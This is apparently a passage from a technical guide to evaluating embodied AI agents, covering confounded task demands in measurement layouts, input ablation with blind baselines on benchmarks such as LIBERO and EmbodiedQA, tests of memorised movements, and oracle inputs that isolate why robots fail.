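A more basic problem arises when two demands always occur together. Suppose a tester gives agents A and B from the invented example only two kinds of task, one with the reward near and briefly hidden, the other with it far away and hidden for longer. Both agents pass 88% of the first kind and 10% of the second. Because their results are the same on average, no number of episodes or statistical method can show which agent has trouble with distance and which with hidden rewards. The tester needs tasks where the reward is far away but briefly hidden, or near but hidden for longer.

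If the layout includes both abilities, the sampling program should at least report wide uncertainty. Leaving the true cause out of the layout is more dangerous, because the estimate can then be wrong but have little uncertainty. Agent 19 failed all the cup and grid tasks only because of their type, which was not among Team B's demands. All of those tasks have ramps, so the layout estimated the agent's ramp ability at 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

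Agent 23 is a similar case. It passed the cup tasks, the only object permanence tasks without platforms, so Team B concluded that it had trouble with platforms as well as weak object permanence. Burden and colleagues rightly call this a reasonable reading of the data, but blaming the platforms was a mistake. The layout still predicted this agent's held-out results almost perfectly, with a Brier score of 0.012, because the held-out tasks came from the same battery, where platforms and task type went together in the same way. A cup task with a platform would have exposed the mistake. Accurate predictions on tasks from the same battery are therefore weak evidence that the estimated abilities are the right ones.

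In a three-dimensional arena, a wall that hides a reward also blocks the direct path to it, so hidden rewards tend to require longer routes. Burden and colleagues annotated distance in the object permanence battery as the Manhattan distance, which adds the sideways and forward distances and ignores walls. The extra walking needed to get around a wall therefore doesn't count as a navigation demand, and the layout may attribute the resulting failures to poor object permanence. Annotating each task with the length of the shortest walkable route would reduce this problem.

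A tester can look for such overlaps before running any agent by calculating how strongly each pair of demands is correlated across the tasks. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, found an extreme case in a contest for agents that have to cooperate. Other researchers had annotated its 51 scenarios with 16 yes-or-no demands. Time pressure, ostracism and the choice of a partner were present in exactly the same scenarios. Teaching and sanctioning also always occurred together. Tešić and colleagues kept one demand from each group. This makes it possible to estimate abilities, but an ability labelled "time pressure" could just as well be the ability to deal with ostracism.

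The researchers also compared the layouts with general-purpose prediction programs that used the same demands. Both the layouts and the programs predicted the scores of several contest entries poorly, which suggests that the demands did not capture what mattered. The researchers interpreted an entry's abilities only if its layout explained more than 25% of the variation in scores on held-out data. This minimum is sensible, although agent 23 would have passed it easily.

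### Comparison with item response theory

Psychologists have long used similar curves in item response theory, which models the chance of a correct answer from a person's ability and a question's difficulty. The main difference is that item response theory estimates difficulty from the answers of many test-takers, so a question is hard if few of them get it right. In a measurement layout, the analyst sets the demands in advance, which makes it possible to assess a single agent.

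*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* took the population-based approach, calibrating more than 5,000 safety questions using the answers of 192 language models. A model's performance could then be predicted from 1–3% of the questions, but few testers of embodied agents have 192 agents to work with. Burden and colleagues add that estimates from item response theory can change whenever new systems join the population, which happens constantly in AI. Avoiding this requires somebody to annotate the tasks, and a wrong annotation distorts the estimates in a way that more test results won't fix.

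### Language models as annotators and test-takers

Annotating thousands of tasks by hand is expensive. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) instead used two language models to rate how much each of about 19,500 items from existing benchmarks required each of 18 abilities, from 0 (not needed) to 5. The two models' ratings hardly agreed for attention and prospective memory (remembering to do something later), so the researchers dropped both abilities. Hard questions tend to be hard in several ways, so ratings for many of the remaining 16 abilities rose and fell together. The researchers therefore merged these 16 abilities into eight.

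They then estimated these eight abilities for six language models, from GPT-4o-mini to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Object permanence was the weakest on average and the hardest to separate from the others. Its estimate had an average correlation of 0.73 with that of the ability most entangled with it, so a low value could partly reflect a weakness in another ability. The models answered benchmark questions rather than moving through an arena, so the result is weak evidence of how they would search for a reward behind a wall.

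Prunty and colleagues found another limit on what can be learned from one agent's results. Their layout included a constant that raised or lowered an agent's chances on every item. Adding 1 to every ability and subtracting 1 from the constant leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the data fit both sets of values equally well. In a test with 20 simulated agents, they recovered each agent's relative strengths and weaknesses well however they treated the constant (a correlation of 0.92 with the truth). They could hardly recover an agent's overall level when each agent had its own constant (0.12), but recovered it almost perfectly when all agents shared one (0.98). Comparing agents' overall levels with this layout therefore requires an assumption about what the agents have in common.

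The 20 simulated agents were an easier test than Team A's, because Prunty and colleagues generated the results with the same formula they used to analyse them. They acknowledge that this can't show whether real performance follows the formula. Team A also built agents that Team B's layout did not fit, and including them raised the error for object permanence from 0.13 to 0.28. To judge how far to trust an estimate for a real agent, a tester should also simulate agents that the layout does not fit, including some that succeed by habit.

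## Removing inputs to check a reported success

A robot that picks up the right bottle may not have needed its camera, or the instruction that named the bottle. A measurement layout still counts the pass as evidence of the abilities that the analyst thinks the task requires. To check whether the agent needed an input, the tester can use input ablation, which means removing or blanking that input and measuring how far the score falls. If the agent still succeeds with its camera covered, its success does not show that it used the camera.

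### Blanking an input and retraining without it

A tester can blank the input at test time without changing the trained agent, or train a new agent that never receives the input.

Blanking an input tests one particular agent. If the agent still succeeds, it doesn't need that input, and the benchmark can be passed without it. A failure is harder to interpret. The agent may rely on the input, or the blank may have disrupted it because it was never given a black image or an empty instruction in training.

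Retraining avoids this problem because the new agent has never had the input. If the new agent scores as well as the original, agents can solve the benchmark without the input, so even a perfect score does not show that an agent uses it. But the new agent may work differently from the original, so its success is weak evidence of how the original succeeds. If the new agent fails, the task probably requires the input, unless the training went badly.

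| Blanked at test time | Retrained without the input | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Neither the agent nor the benchmark needs the input |
| Fails | Succeeds | The benchmark doesn't need the input, but the original agent relies on it or the blank disrupted it |
| Fails | Fails | The task requires the input |
| Succeeds | Fails | The retraining went badly, since the blanked agent can do the task |

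Success has to mean doing better than chance. If a scene allows ten equally likely tasks and the robot doesn't know which one to do, it will still do the right one about 10% of the time.

### What to show the agent instead

A tester who blanks a camera at test time has to put something in place of its images. The usual options mislead in different ways:

- A black image contains no information about the scene, but it looks like nothing the agent saw in training, unless the training included darkness.
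- Random noise is just as unfamiliar, and it changes at every step, which can make the agent's movements erratic.
- A frozen frame, such as the first image of the episode repeated throughout, looks normal but still shows where the target started. An agent that succeeds with it doesn't need fresh images, but it may well need the first one.
- Frames from another episode look normal but contain false information, so they can push the score below what the agent would get with no image at all.

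Suppose the target is in one of three places, and the borrowed frames always show it in one of the other two. An agent that follows its camera scores 0%, while one that ignores its camera and guesses scores 33%. Borrowed frames are therefore a good way to detect whether an agent uses its camera, but they don't give a good estimate of how well it would do without one.

Testing an agent with several substitutes for its images helps to show whether it fails because it lost information or because the substitutes look strange. If it fails with black images and noise but does as well as ever with frames from other episodes, it was probably reacting to the unfamiliar input. If it also fails with frames from other episodes, it was probably using what the original images showed.

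### Answering questions about a house without looking

In Embodied Question Answering, an agent starts somewhere in a simulated house, receives a question such as "What color is the car?", and has to find the car before it answers. In an early and influential ablation, *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand et al., 2018) tested models that received only the question. One model looked up the same question in the training data, or the most similar one, and gave that question's most common answer.

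This lookup was right 48.45% of the time. The best agent with a camera scored 53.58% when it started 10 steps from the object, but only 44.32% when it started 50 steps away. Always giving the most common answer in the whole dataset scored 17.15%, so the lookup must have relied on patterns in the answers to particular questions. All but six of the test questions also appeared in the training data, which gave it many chances to do so. A model that received the last five images from an ideal route to the object reached only 56.5%, though those images did not always offer the best view.

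Anand and colleagues concluded that existing methods were not effective at using what they saw. Their baselines show that the benchmark was a poor test of sight, but not that the agents ignored their cameras. An agent that ignored its camera should do equally well from any starting point, yet in the published scores the best agent lost 9 points when it started further away. What it saw evidently affected its answers, and often made them worse when it started at a distance.

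*Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) defends the agents with cameras by arguing that they navigated much better than the blind model, which moved at random. Good navigation shows that an agent uses its camera to move. However, an agent could walk up to the car and still give the most common answer for cars, which repainting the car would reveal.

Thomason and colleagues (2019) extended blind baselines to navigation. These baselines are now a common control. For example, *E3VS-Bench* (2026), which tests question answering about three-dimensional scenes, includes models that receive only the text.

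A blind baseline would also be useful for *EmbodiedBench* (2025), which tests vision-language models as controllers of simulated agents. In its experiments, using very high resolution or adding images from several steps or viewpoints had limited or even negative effects. This is weak evidence about whether the models need images at all, since a second image may be useless even when the first is essential.

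The models' responses suggest that the text supplies much of the information they use. In the examples on Stanford AIMS Lab's *EmbodiedBench* page, the models had to move hammers from a brown table to a counter. Qwen-VL-Max reported that it saw no hammer on the table, but went to the table because the instruction named it, and succeeded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported seeing a hammer and failed.

In another example, six models had to stack a maroon cylinder and a navy one. All six listed the same coordinates for the four cylinders in the scene, but they disagreed about the colours. The coordinates presumably came from the prompt, and the colours from the image. With a blank image, a model would still have the coordinates, and by guessing it would pick the right two cylinders in the right order one time in 12.

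### When the scene gives away the instruction

The clearest recent ablations use LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm moves household objects. Researchers often use it to test vision-language-action models (VLAs), which follow written instructions. It has four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The test tasks match the training tasks except for slight differences in where the objects start.

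Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a model on all four suites without ever giving it an instruction. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Let It Be Simple*, removed each input in turn from a much smaller model. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, left the instruction in place but blocked the connections through which it could affect the actions of π0.5, a widely used VLA. The success rates, in percent, were:

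| Study | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues | Present | 97.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 97.4 |
| | Removed | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | Present | 96.4 | 99.6 | 85.2 | 96.8 |
| | Removed | 82.0 | 97.2 | 55.2 | 8.8 |
| Shi and colleagues | Present | 98.5 | 99.5 | 93.5 | 96.0 |
| | Blocked | 70.5 | 46.0 | 71.5 | 10.5 |

In the Goal suite, all ten tasks take place in the same scene. The scene has a bowl, a stove and a drawer, so the task could be "put bowl in drawer" or "put bowl on stove", and only the instruction specifies which. Without the instruction, a model can do no better than guess among the ten tasks, and success rates were close to 10% in all three studies.

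Lian and colleagues report that each scene in the other three suites is paired with a single task. A model that has seen a particular set of objects in training can therefore identify the task from the image.

Lian and colleagues express this as a limit on what the instruction can add. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. Then

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The information that the instruction and the action share, beyond what the image already provides, can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. With one task per scene, that uncertainty is 0, so the instruction can't add any information about the action. With ten equally likely tasks per scene, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

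This limits what a network can learn from the training data, but it doesn't determine how a trained network works. A network could still use the instruction even when the image is enough. The results for the Object suite suggest that π0.5 does something like this. Lian and colleagues' model learned to do the tasks without instructions and scored 99.6%, so the suite doesn't require them. Yet π0.5, which had trained with instructions, fell to 46.0% when they could no longer affect its actions, either because it relied on them or because the blocking disrupted it.

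Most tasks in the Long suite combine two steps, so any loss of information probably reduces success more. If removing an input lowers the success rate of each step to 90%, the robot completes both only 81% of the time. Removing the instruction lowered the success rate of Lian and colleagues' model by 6 points on this suite and that of Chen and colleagues' model by 30. The second model's small size may explain part of the difference.

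RoboCasa, another set of simulated household tasks, has the same weakness as LIBERO. On 24 of its tasks, Lian and colleagues' model scored 44.6% without instructions and 47.8% with them.

A third experiment is harder to interpret. Lian and colleagues trained on recordings of real robots and tested in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the recordings. Without instructions, success was near 0%, which they attribute to a visual shortcut that failed in unfamiliar surroundings. But a similar model with instructions averaged 55.2% in the same surroundings, so the instructions probably supplied something that the images did not. The training errors also suggest this. Lian and colleagues call them comparable, but the error was over 60% higher without instructions (0.13) than with them (0.08).

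### Removing the cameras and the arm's position

Robot arms usually receive more than an image and an instruction. Many have a second camera on the wrist, and a reading of the arm's own position. Chen and colleagues removed these too, with the following success rates in percent:

| Removed | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.4 | 99.6 | 96.8 | 85.2 |
| Image | 82.2 | 96.0 | 85.4 | 31.8 |
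| Wrist camera | 92.2 | 96.4 | 88.0 | 53.2 |
| Arm position | 33.8 | 18.2 | 44.0 | 2.0 |

The 96.0% in the second row may not be evidence that the robot could work without sight. The wrist camera has its own row, so "image" may refer only to the main camera, in which case the robot still had a close-up view. Success with no view at all would be remarkable, although Chen and colleagues note that the Object suite keeps its layouts fixed and changes only the target, so the robot could learn where to reach.

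In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) blacked out the cameras of trained models at test time. When every camera image was black, success fell to nearly zero. When only the main camera was black, three models with wrist cameras still scored 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3%, so the wrist view alone was enough for many of the tasks. The blanked models may have scored lower partly because a black image is an unusual input, but the two studies used different models, so comparing them can't establish this.

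The last row is the most surprising, because the cameras can see the arm. Chen and colleagues seem to have retrained the model without the position reading, since this version predicted the movements in recorded demonstrations about as accurately as the full model. But it usually failed when it controlled the arm.

To find out why, they saved the simulator's exact state shortly before the grasp in failed runs. They then ran 36 continuations with each model from those same states. The full model succeeded in 94.4% of them and the model without the position reading in 5.6%. The failed runs were therefore still recoverable, and having the reading caused the higher success rate.

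Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reading helps less by adding information than by presenting it in a form that is easy to learn from. It may help the model recover when the arm drifts from the demonstrated path. A large drop after removing an input therefore doesn't prove that the other inputs lacked the same information.

### Redundant inputs can still be in use

If removing an input doesn't lower an agent's score, the agent can do the task without that input. It may still use the input when it is available, because inputs can be redundant. Similarly, people who often find a room by its number may also remember where it is, so removing the number from the door would not slow them down.

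Fei and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions completely. They gave OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA, an empty instruction at test time. They report that its success remained largely unchanged on the Object suite and dropped significantly only on the Long suite.

This is hard to reconcile with the Goal suite, where a model without instructions has to guess among ten tasks. The starting images could contain a clue to the task, but Lian and colleagues' model would have benefited from learning such a clue and still scored 9.8%. A tester who saw no drop on Goal should first check that the empty instruction reached the model.

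The claim that the models completely ignore their instructions also conflicts with other results in the same study. When Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions, success fell by an average of 25.3 points across ten models, and OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 26.8%. Rewording would not affect a model that ignored the text. The drop doesn't prove that the models used the instructions' meaning, since unfamiliar text may have disrupted them, but the text clearly affected what they did.

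Shi and colleagues' experiment gives a striking example of a redundant route. In π0.5, the images and the instruction first exchange information, and the part of the model that generates actions then reads both. The researchers blocked these connections separately and together:

| Connections blocked | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| From instruction to actions | 96.5% | 39.0% |
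| Between instruction and images | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| Both | 10.5% | 71.5% |

On Goal, the one suite where π0.5 needs its instructions, cutting the direct route from the instruction to the actions made no difference, because the instruction still reached the actions through the model's processing of the images. Success collapsed only when the researchers cut that route. A tester who cut only the direct route might have wrongly concluded that π0.5 ignores its instructions.

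The results for Long also show that an ablation can do more than remove information. Success was higher with both routes blocked than with either one blocked alone. Blocking both removes at least as much information as blocking one, so a lack of information can't explain why success was lower with only one blocked. The partial blocks must have disrupted the model in some other way.

Shi and colleagues included a control for the disruption that blocking itself might cause. In OpenVLA, blocking a token that only marks a new line lowered performance by 0.4 points, while blocking the prompt lowered it by 70.5. This makes it unlikely that blocking just any connection would cause a collapse, but it doesn't rule out disruption from larger blocks. They also warn against equating the failures they induced with those that occur naturally in unfamiliar conditions.

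Making a redundant input conflict with another input is a better test of whether an agent uses it. Fei and colleagues changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce" in a scene that contained both. Success on such tasks fell almost to zero, and the robot often carried out the original task. It followed the image over the instruction in these scenes, where training had always paired the image with one task. This supports the claim that a model may disregard its instruction when the scene has always been enough to identify the task, which is narrower than the claim Fei and colleagues make.

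### Changing the picture but not the task

When a model fails with a black image, it is hard to tell how much of the failure comes from the lost information and how much from the unfamiliar look. One way to measure the second effect is to change how a scene looks while keeping the task the same. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simple platform game, in which the agent sees a 128-by-128-pixel image and has to run and jump to the right. The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test versions. The two versions in each pair differ in one visual feature and have identical physics and rewards.

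The reasoning behind it applies to agents without memory. Let O(o | s) be the probability that the game displays image o in state s, and π(a | o) the probability that the agent responds with action a. The chance that the agent takes action a in state s is then

P(a | s) = Σₒ π(a | o) × O(o | s).

A visual change affects only O. The game is no harder, so if the score falls, it must be because the agent responds differently to the new images.

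Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten agents for each pair, with different random seeds. The average success rates were:

| What changed | Pairs | Training version | Test version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Distracting objects | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Image filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Colour of the level | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 |

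These figures are, if anything, generous to the agents, because the researchers recorded each agent's best result at any point in its training.

Some of the filters, such as heavy noise or extreme contrast, can also hide an obstacle, so a tester should still run the input check. But one of the worst changes, a 180-degree shift in hue, cut the success rate by 98.8% even though it mostly replaces colours with their opposites and leaves the shapes in place. An agent can therefore fail badly even when the image still contains nearly everything it needs.

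Variety in training made a large difference. Agents trained only on a black background lost 92.2% of their successes when tested on a purple one, while those trained with three background pictures lost none when tested on a fourth.

A blind baseline policy that always runs right and jumps, whatever the image shows, succeeds in the game 59% of the time. Judged on success alone, it looks fairly competent, but it earns far less reward than the trained agents, partly because the game penalises jumping.

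With filtered images, the trained agents succeeded 11% of the time, much less often than this blind policy. The filter affected them, so they can't have been ignoring the image. They had probably learned to time their jumps by what they saw, and the filter made them jump at the wrong moments. Their average distance fell by only 11.7%, so they were still running right but rarely finishing.

### Did the robots memorise their movements?

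In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested VLAs that scored over 90% on the standard LIBERO tasks. When they changed the objects' positions or the task, success often fell to 0%. They attribute the original scores to memorisation of movements and layouts.

In some tests, a robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When researchers replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot took the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot grasped at the empty place. When they changed the instruction to "xxx", it still fetched the salad dressing.

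Some of these examples are stronger evidence of a habit than others. The "xxx" result is unsurprising in a scene that has only ever had one task. Taking the soup is also ambiguous, because the request was impossible and the robot had never learned to refuse impossible requests. Grasping at nothing is better evidence. Moving the target gives the best evidence, because the task was possible and the object was visible, but the robot often reached for the old location.

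Even so, the robots were not simply replaying a fixed movement. When Fei and colleagues changed the main camera's viewpoint, the success rate of π0, an earlier relative of π0.5, fell from 94.2% to 15.8%. A fixed movement would have worked just as well after the change, because the objects and the arm would have been in their usual places.

Shi and colleagues found similar evidence with what amounts to an invisible-target baseline. They painted over the target in the robot's image with background but left the real object in place. A robot replaying a memorised movement would still have grasped the object, but success fell by an average of about 76 points for π0.5 and 48 for OpenVLA. The painted patch may have disrupted the models somewhat, though it should look less strange than a black one.

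An agent's failure on a changed image is not enough to establish memorisation, since the platform-game agents failed even when nothing had moved. To distinguish memorisation from trouble with an unfamiliar image, a tester can compare moving the target with changing the image but leaving the target in place. In Fei and colleagues' study, adding distracting objects only slightly reduced the success of five models, including π0, whereas moving the target reduced success substantially. An unfamiliar image is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and these models seem to depend on the target being near its usual place.

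Some models depend more than others on objects being in their original positions. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the object had moved more than 0.2 units, while π0.5 had some success up to about 0.4. With changed positions in the Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two never did. A larger version of Chen and colleagues' model has the same weakness. On the LIBERO-PRO tasks, it averaged 82.6% with reworded instructions and 75.5% with altered objects, but only 2.6% when objects swapped places.

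The evidence fits a model that uses the image to recognise a familiar situation and then makes a familiar movement, with limited adjustment for the target's position. This can reasonably be called memorisation, as long as the word means a learned link between scenes and movements and doesn't imply that the robot ignores the image.

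## Supplying the hidden information to explain a failure

When an agent fails a task, a tester can supply correct information that the agent could not see or did not retain. This information is called an oracle input, and in a simulator it comes directly from the simulator's state. If the agent then succeeds, the lack of that information explains the failure, and the agent's other skills must be good enough for the task. This test is the reverse of input ablation, which removes an input and can show whether a successful agent needed it.

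In T-Maze, which Tao and colleagues recommend as a quick check of memory, the agent sees a signal at the start of a corridor showing which way to turn at the far end. If it turns the wrong way half the time, the tester can show the signal again at the junction. If the agent then always turns correctly, it can read the signal and make the turn, so it must have forgotten the signal on the way. If it still turns the wrong way half the time, forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

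### What a tester can supply

In *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) divide success at an embodied task into four components: perceiving the scene, knowing which action is appropriate, controlling the body, and meeting the constraints of a particular environment. They call the division coarse, and tests with hidden objects also need a component for memory.

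An oracle can take over different parts of the agent's work. Suppose a robot watches a ball go under one of several cups, and the cups then change places:

| What the tester supplies | Example | If success rises, the agent probably had trouble with |
|---|---|---|
| Object labels and depth | "A cup, 40 cm away" | Recognising objects or judging distance |
| Full state | The position of everything, including the ball | Anything missing from its observations |
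| Record of past events | "The ball went under the left cup, then the left and middle cups swapped" | Memory |
| Correct plan | "Lift the middle cup" | Memory, or working out what to do |
| Execution of the movement | The simulator lifts whichever cup the agent chooses | Control |

If the robot succeeds when given the plan but fails when given the record of events, it probably can't work out where the swap put the ball. The tester learns less from supplying the full state, because it helps an agent that forgot the ball as much as one that never saw it. To separate these cases, the tester can supply only facts from the agent's earlier observations.

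Missing information can't fully explain a failure that persists after the information is supplied. The game-playing agents that failed on modified games even when given object descriptions, for example, must have had trouble with more than recognising objects.

### The order of the oracles changes the explanation

Many failures have several causes, so when oracles are added one at a time, the improvement attributed to each depends on the order in which they are added.

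In an invented example, a robot has forgotten which of four cups hides a ball, so it picks the right one 25% of the time. It also manages to lift a cup in only 40% of attempts. Its success rate is 0.25 × 0.4 = 10%, and the two oracles change it as follows:

| | Robot lifts the cup | Simulator lifts the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Robot chooses the cup | 10% | 25% |
| Tester names the cup | 40% | 100% |

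If the tester names the cup first, success rises by 30 points, and supplying execution then adds another 60, so forgetting seems to account for a third of the failures. If the tester supplies execution first, success rises by only 15 points, and naming the cup then adds 75. Forgetting now seems to account for five sixths of the failures, although the robot and the task are the same.

This happens because each oracle helps more once the other obstacle is gone. At the extreme, if a robot can never lift a cup, telling it which cup to lift does not help, even if it has forgotten which one. An oracle that has no effect on its own is therefore weak evidence that the agent already had the information.

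Ratios are more stable than differences here. Naming the cup multiplies success by 4 in either column, and execution multiplies it by 2.5 in either row. But this method only works if the steps are independent and no score is zero. Another option is to average each oracle's gain over all possible orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value. That gives 52.5 points to naming the cup and 37.5 to execution. The average is a fair way to divide the credit, but it doesn't show that the robot needs both.

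It is safest to report every combination. Five oracles have 32 combinations and 120 orders in which to add them, so a tester may have to test fewer. Testing no oracles, each oracle alone, every set of four, and all five together takes 12 conditions and reveals most of the interactions that matter.

### Telling a robot where the hidden cube is

In *RoboMME*, Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave oracle inputs to a robot that had to find covered objects. In the benchmark's four Permanence tasks, containers cover several coloured cubes, and the robot has to uncover the cube of a given colour. The containers also swap places in two of these tasks. The other three groups of tasks involve counting repeated actions, identifying an object from an earlier event (Reference), and copying a demonstrated movement (Imitation).

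The robots ran on π0.5, which acts only on its current images. Once the cubes are under the containers, those images don't show which container is right, so π0.5 can only guess.

The researchers trained two versions of π0.5 to follow written subgoals, then supplied correct subgoals from the simulator. At each point in the task, the robot received the next step. One version got plain subgoals, such as "pick up the green cube". The other also got the object's coordinates in the front camera's image, as in "pick up the green cube at [63, 152]". The success rates, in percent, were:

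| | Counting | Permanence | Reference | Imitation | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot without memory or subgoals | 28.78 | 17.00 | 17.17 | 8.78 | 17.93 |
| Robot with true subgoals, no locations | 82.56 | 21.56 | 32.28 | 61.94 | 49.58 |
| Robot with true subgoals and locations | 83.86 | 93.31 | 95.17 | 63.98 | 84.08 |
| People, with flawless execution | 88.50 | 91.00 | 93.00 | 89.50 | 90.50 |
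| Gemini-2.5-Pro, with flawless execution | 62.00 | 49.50 | 54.00 | 26.00 | 47.88 |

The averages in the last column obscure differences between tasks. On the Permanence tasks, plain subgoals barely helped because they did not identify the right container. Adding the location raised success from 21.56% to 93.31%, so the robot could evidently lift the container once it was told which one. On the Counting tasks, adding locations made almost no difference because the plain subgoals already specified when to stop picking up cubes and press the button.

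On average, the plain subgoals added 32 points and the locations another 35, but Dai and colleagues did not test locations without subgoals. The averages therefore do not show that plans and locations each account for about half of the failures. On the Permanence tasks, a location alone might have been nearly enough.

The human score is not a ceiling for the robot either. Eighteen people watched the videos, chose each action from a list and clicked on the object, relying on memory, and a planner then carried out the action without error. The robot was given the locations, so it didn't have to remember them, but it had to control the arm itself. About 80% of the difference between the human and robot averages comes from one task, inserting a peg into a box. People scored 98% on that task and the robot scored 15.56%, because the planner inserted the peg for the people.

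### Finding where the information was lost

π0.5 has no memory, so its failure to find covered cubes was predictable. Oracles are more useful for robots that are supposed to remember. Dai and colleagues built a version of π0.5 that kept 32 frames from its past, and it was their best robot overall without an oracle, at 44.51%. On the Permanence tasks, however, it managed only 25.11%. Since the version with true locations reached 93.31%, the obstacle was very probably finding or using the right information in those frames, not lifting the container.

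Their cleanest comparison used exactly the same robot and changed only the source of the subgoals, which came either from the simulator or from a small vision-language model that they had trained for the purpose:

| Permanence task | Predicted subgoals | True subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes covered in a video | 88.67% | 98.78% |
| Cubes covered in a video, then swapped | 30.67% | 99.22% |
| Cubes covered while the robot presses a button | 24.00% | 95.00% |
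| Cubes covered during the button press, then swapped | 14.00% | 80.22% |

The vision-language model could usually find a covered cube after watching a video, but it lost track of the cube when the containers moved. The score in the third row is low for a different reason: in the button tasks, the model received only the current image and its own earlier subgoals. By the time it had to name a container, the cubes were out of sight, and an earlier subgoal such as "press the button" would not have recorded where they were. MemER, a system that stores selected images from earlier in the episode, scored 72% on this task.

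Gemini-2.5-Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025, had help with movement instead, because the planner carried out its choices. It scored 86% and 82% on the tasks where the containers stayed put, but 18% and 12% on those where they swapped. Clumsy movement can't explain those failures, so Gemini could remember a location but had trouble updating it after a swap.

### Carrying out the movement for the agent

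In some tasks, no viewpoint reveals the hidden information. A spring looks the same whether stiff or soft, so the agent has to hang a weight on it to find out. In *EmbodiedLab*, Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a simulated laboratory with 35 experiments of this kind. The agent gets a goal but no method. It has to operate the apparatus with a robot arm, read the instruments through cameras, and decide when it has enough readings.

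The researchers tested seven general-purpose models, which controlled the arm by writing code. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 41.4% of the tasks, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 35.7%. Four scored below 9%. Giving the agents the true depth of the objects they selected, together with a planner that steered the arm around obstacles, changed success rates by at most 10 percentage points.

Three of the models then attempted five of the tasks with different kinds of help. The method came as a handout with the procedure and formulas. For execution, the agents could call tools that performed each operation and never failed. The success rates, in percent, were:

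| Supplied | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Method | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Execution | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Method and execution | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| Instrument readings as text (27 tasks) | 96 | 96 | 100 |

The method on its own made no difference, but that doesn't show that the agents knew how to do the experiments. They failed at the movements so often that even a perfect plan could not have helped much. The third row is much better evidence, because with the movements taken care of, the agents worked out a method themselves and usually got the right answer. (The ready-made operations may have given them some hints.)

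Kimi K3's results show the order problem. Adding the method first changes nothing, and adding execution then gains 40 points, but adding execution first gains 70 points and adding the method then loses 30. Gao and colleagues report that agents with the handout followed its steps without adapting to the state of the apparatus, for example by reading a pointer before the tray had come to rest. That may be right, but it is uncertain whether the handout did any harm. If each percentage represents ten runs, as the round numbers suggest, adding the method to execution took the three agents together from 24 successes in 30 to 19, which could well be chance. The rise from 2 successes to 24 when execution was added could not be chance.

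Gao and colleagues conclude that handling objects is the bottleneck, rather than three-dimensional perception or motion planning. The results support this for the agents as they are now. But true depth had little chance to help an agent that drops what it picks up, so it might help more once the agent's grip improves.

A second analysis in the study has a similar limitation. The researchers classified each failed run by its first decisive error, meaning the earliest uncorrected mistake that made success impossible. Errors in acting on the apparatus accounted for 62% to 80% of each agent's failed runs. Because this method counts only the earliest decisive error, it can miss later obstacles that the agent never reached. Two other problems appeared when the tools took over the movements: the agents misread a lens position from an out-of-focus image, and they did not correct for heat loss when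 measuring specific heat.

### Testing knowledge with a simple movement

Taking over an agent's movements isn't always practical, because a vision-language-action model produces only movements. Experimenters can instead make the movement so easy that it should rarely cause a failure. Kachaev and colleagues had a robot answer questions by putting a cube on one of two pictures, following instructions such as "Put the cube on the more smiling person". They collected 1,720 questions in 12 categories and asked each one twice, swapping the pictures' positions the second time.

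Swapping the pictures is essential because it prevents a habit of choosing one side from raising a model's average score. On questions about symmetry, the model SpatialVLA habitually went left. It scored 90% when the answer was on the left and 0% when it was on the right, for an average of 45%.

A model that knows nothing but always reaches one of the two pictures should score 50%. The researchers treated a score as different from chance if it was more than 1.96 × √(0.25/N) away from 50%, where N is the number of episodes. For the usual 300 episodes, that is 5.7 percentage points. But the two versions of each question are not independent, and counting only the 150 different questions widens the margin to 8 points. The choice of margin affects their claim that no robot model beat chance on symmetry, because Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 scored 58%, which is above chance by the 5.7-point margin but not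 by the 8-point one.

Most of the robot models did well on colour and poorly on anything more demanding. π0, for example, put the cube on the right colour 86% of the time but scored 51% on emotions. The colour questions work as a control task because they need the same movement as the harder questions. π0 could follow this kind of instruction and reach the pictures, so poor motor control probably doesn't explain its score on emotions.

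Perception is harder to rule out, since a facial expression is a finer detail than a colour. Kachaev and colleagues therefore asked ordinary vision-language models similar questions about the first frame of each episode, with answers in text. Qwen3-8B was right about emotions 86% of the time with images of only 224 by 224 pixels, so the information was in the image, but π0 may still have been unable to extract it. The researchers accept that their test does not fully isolate knowledge.

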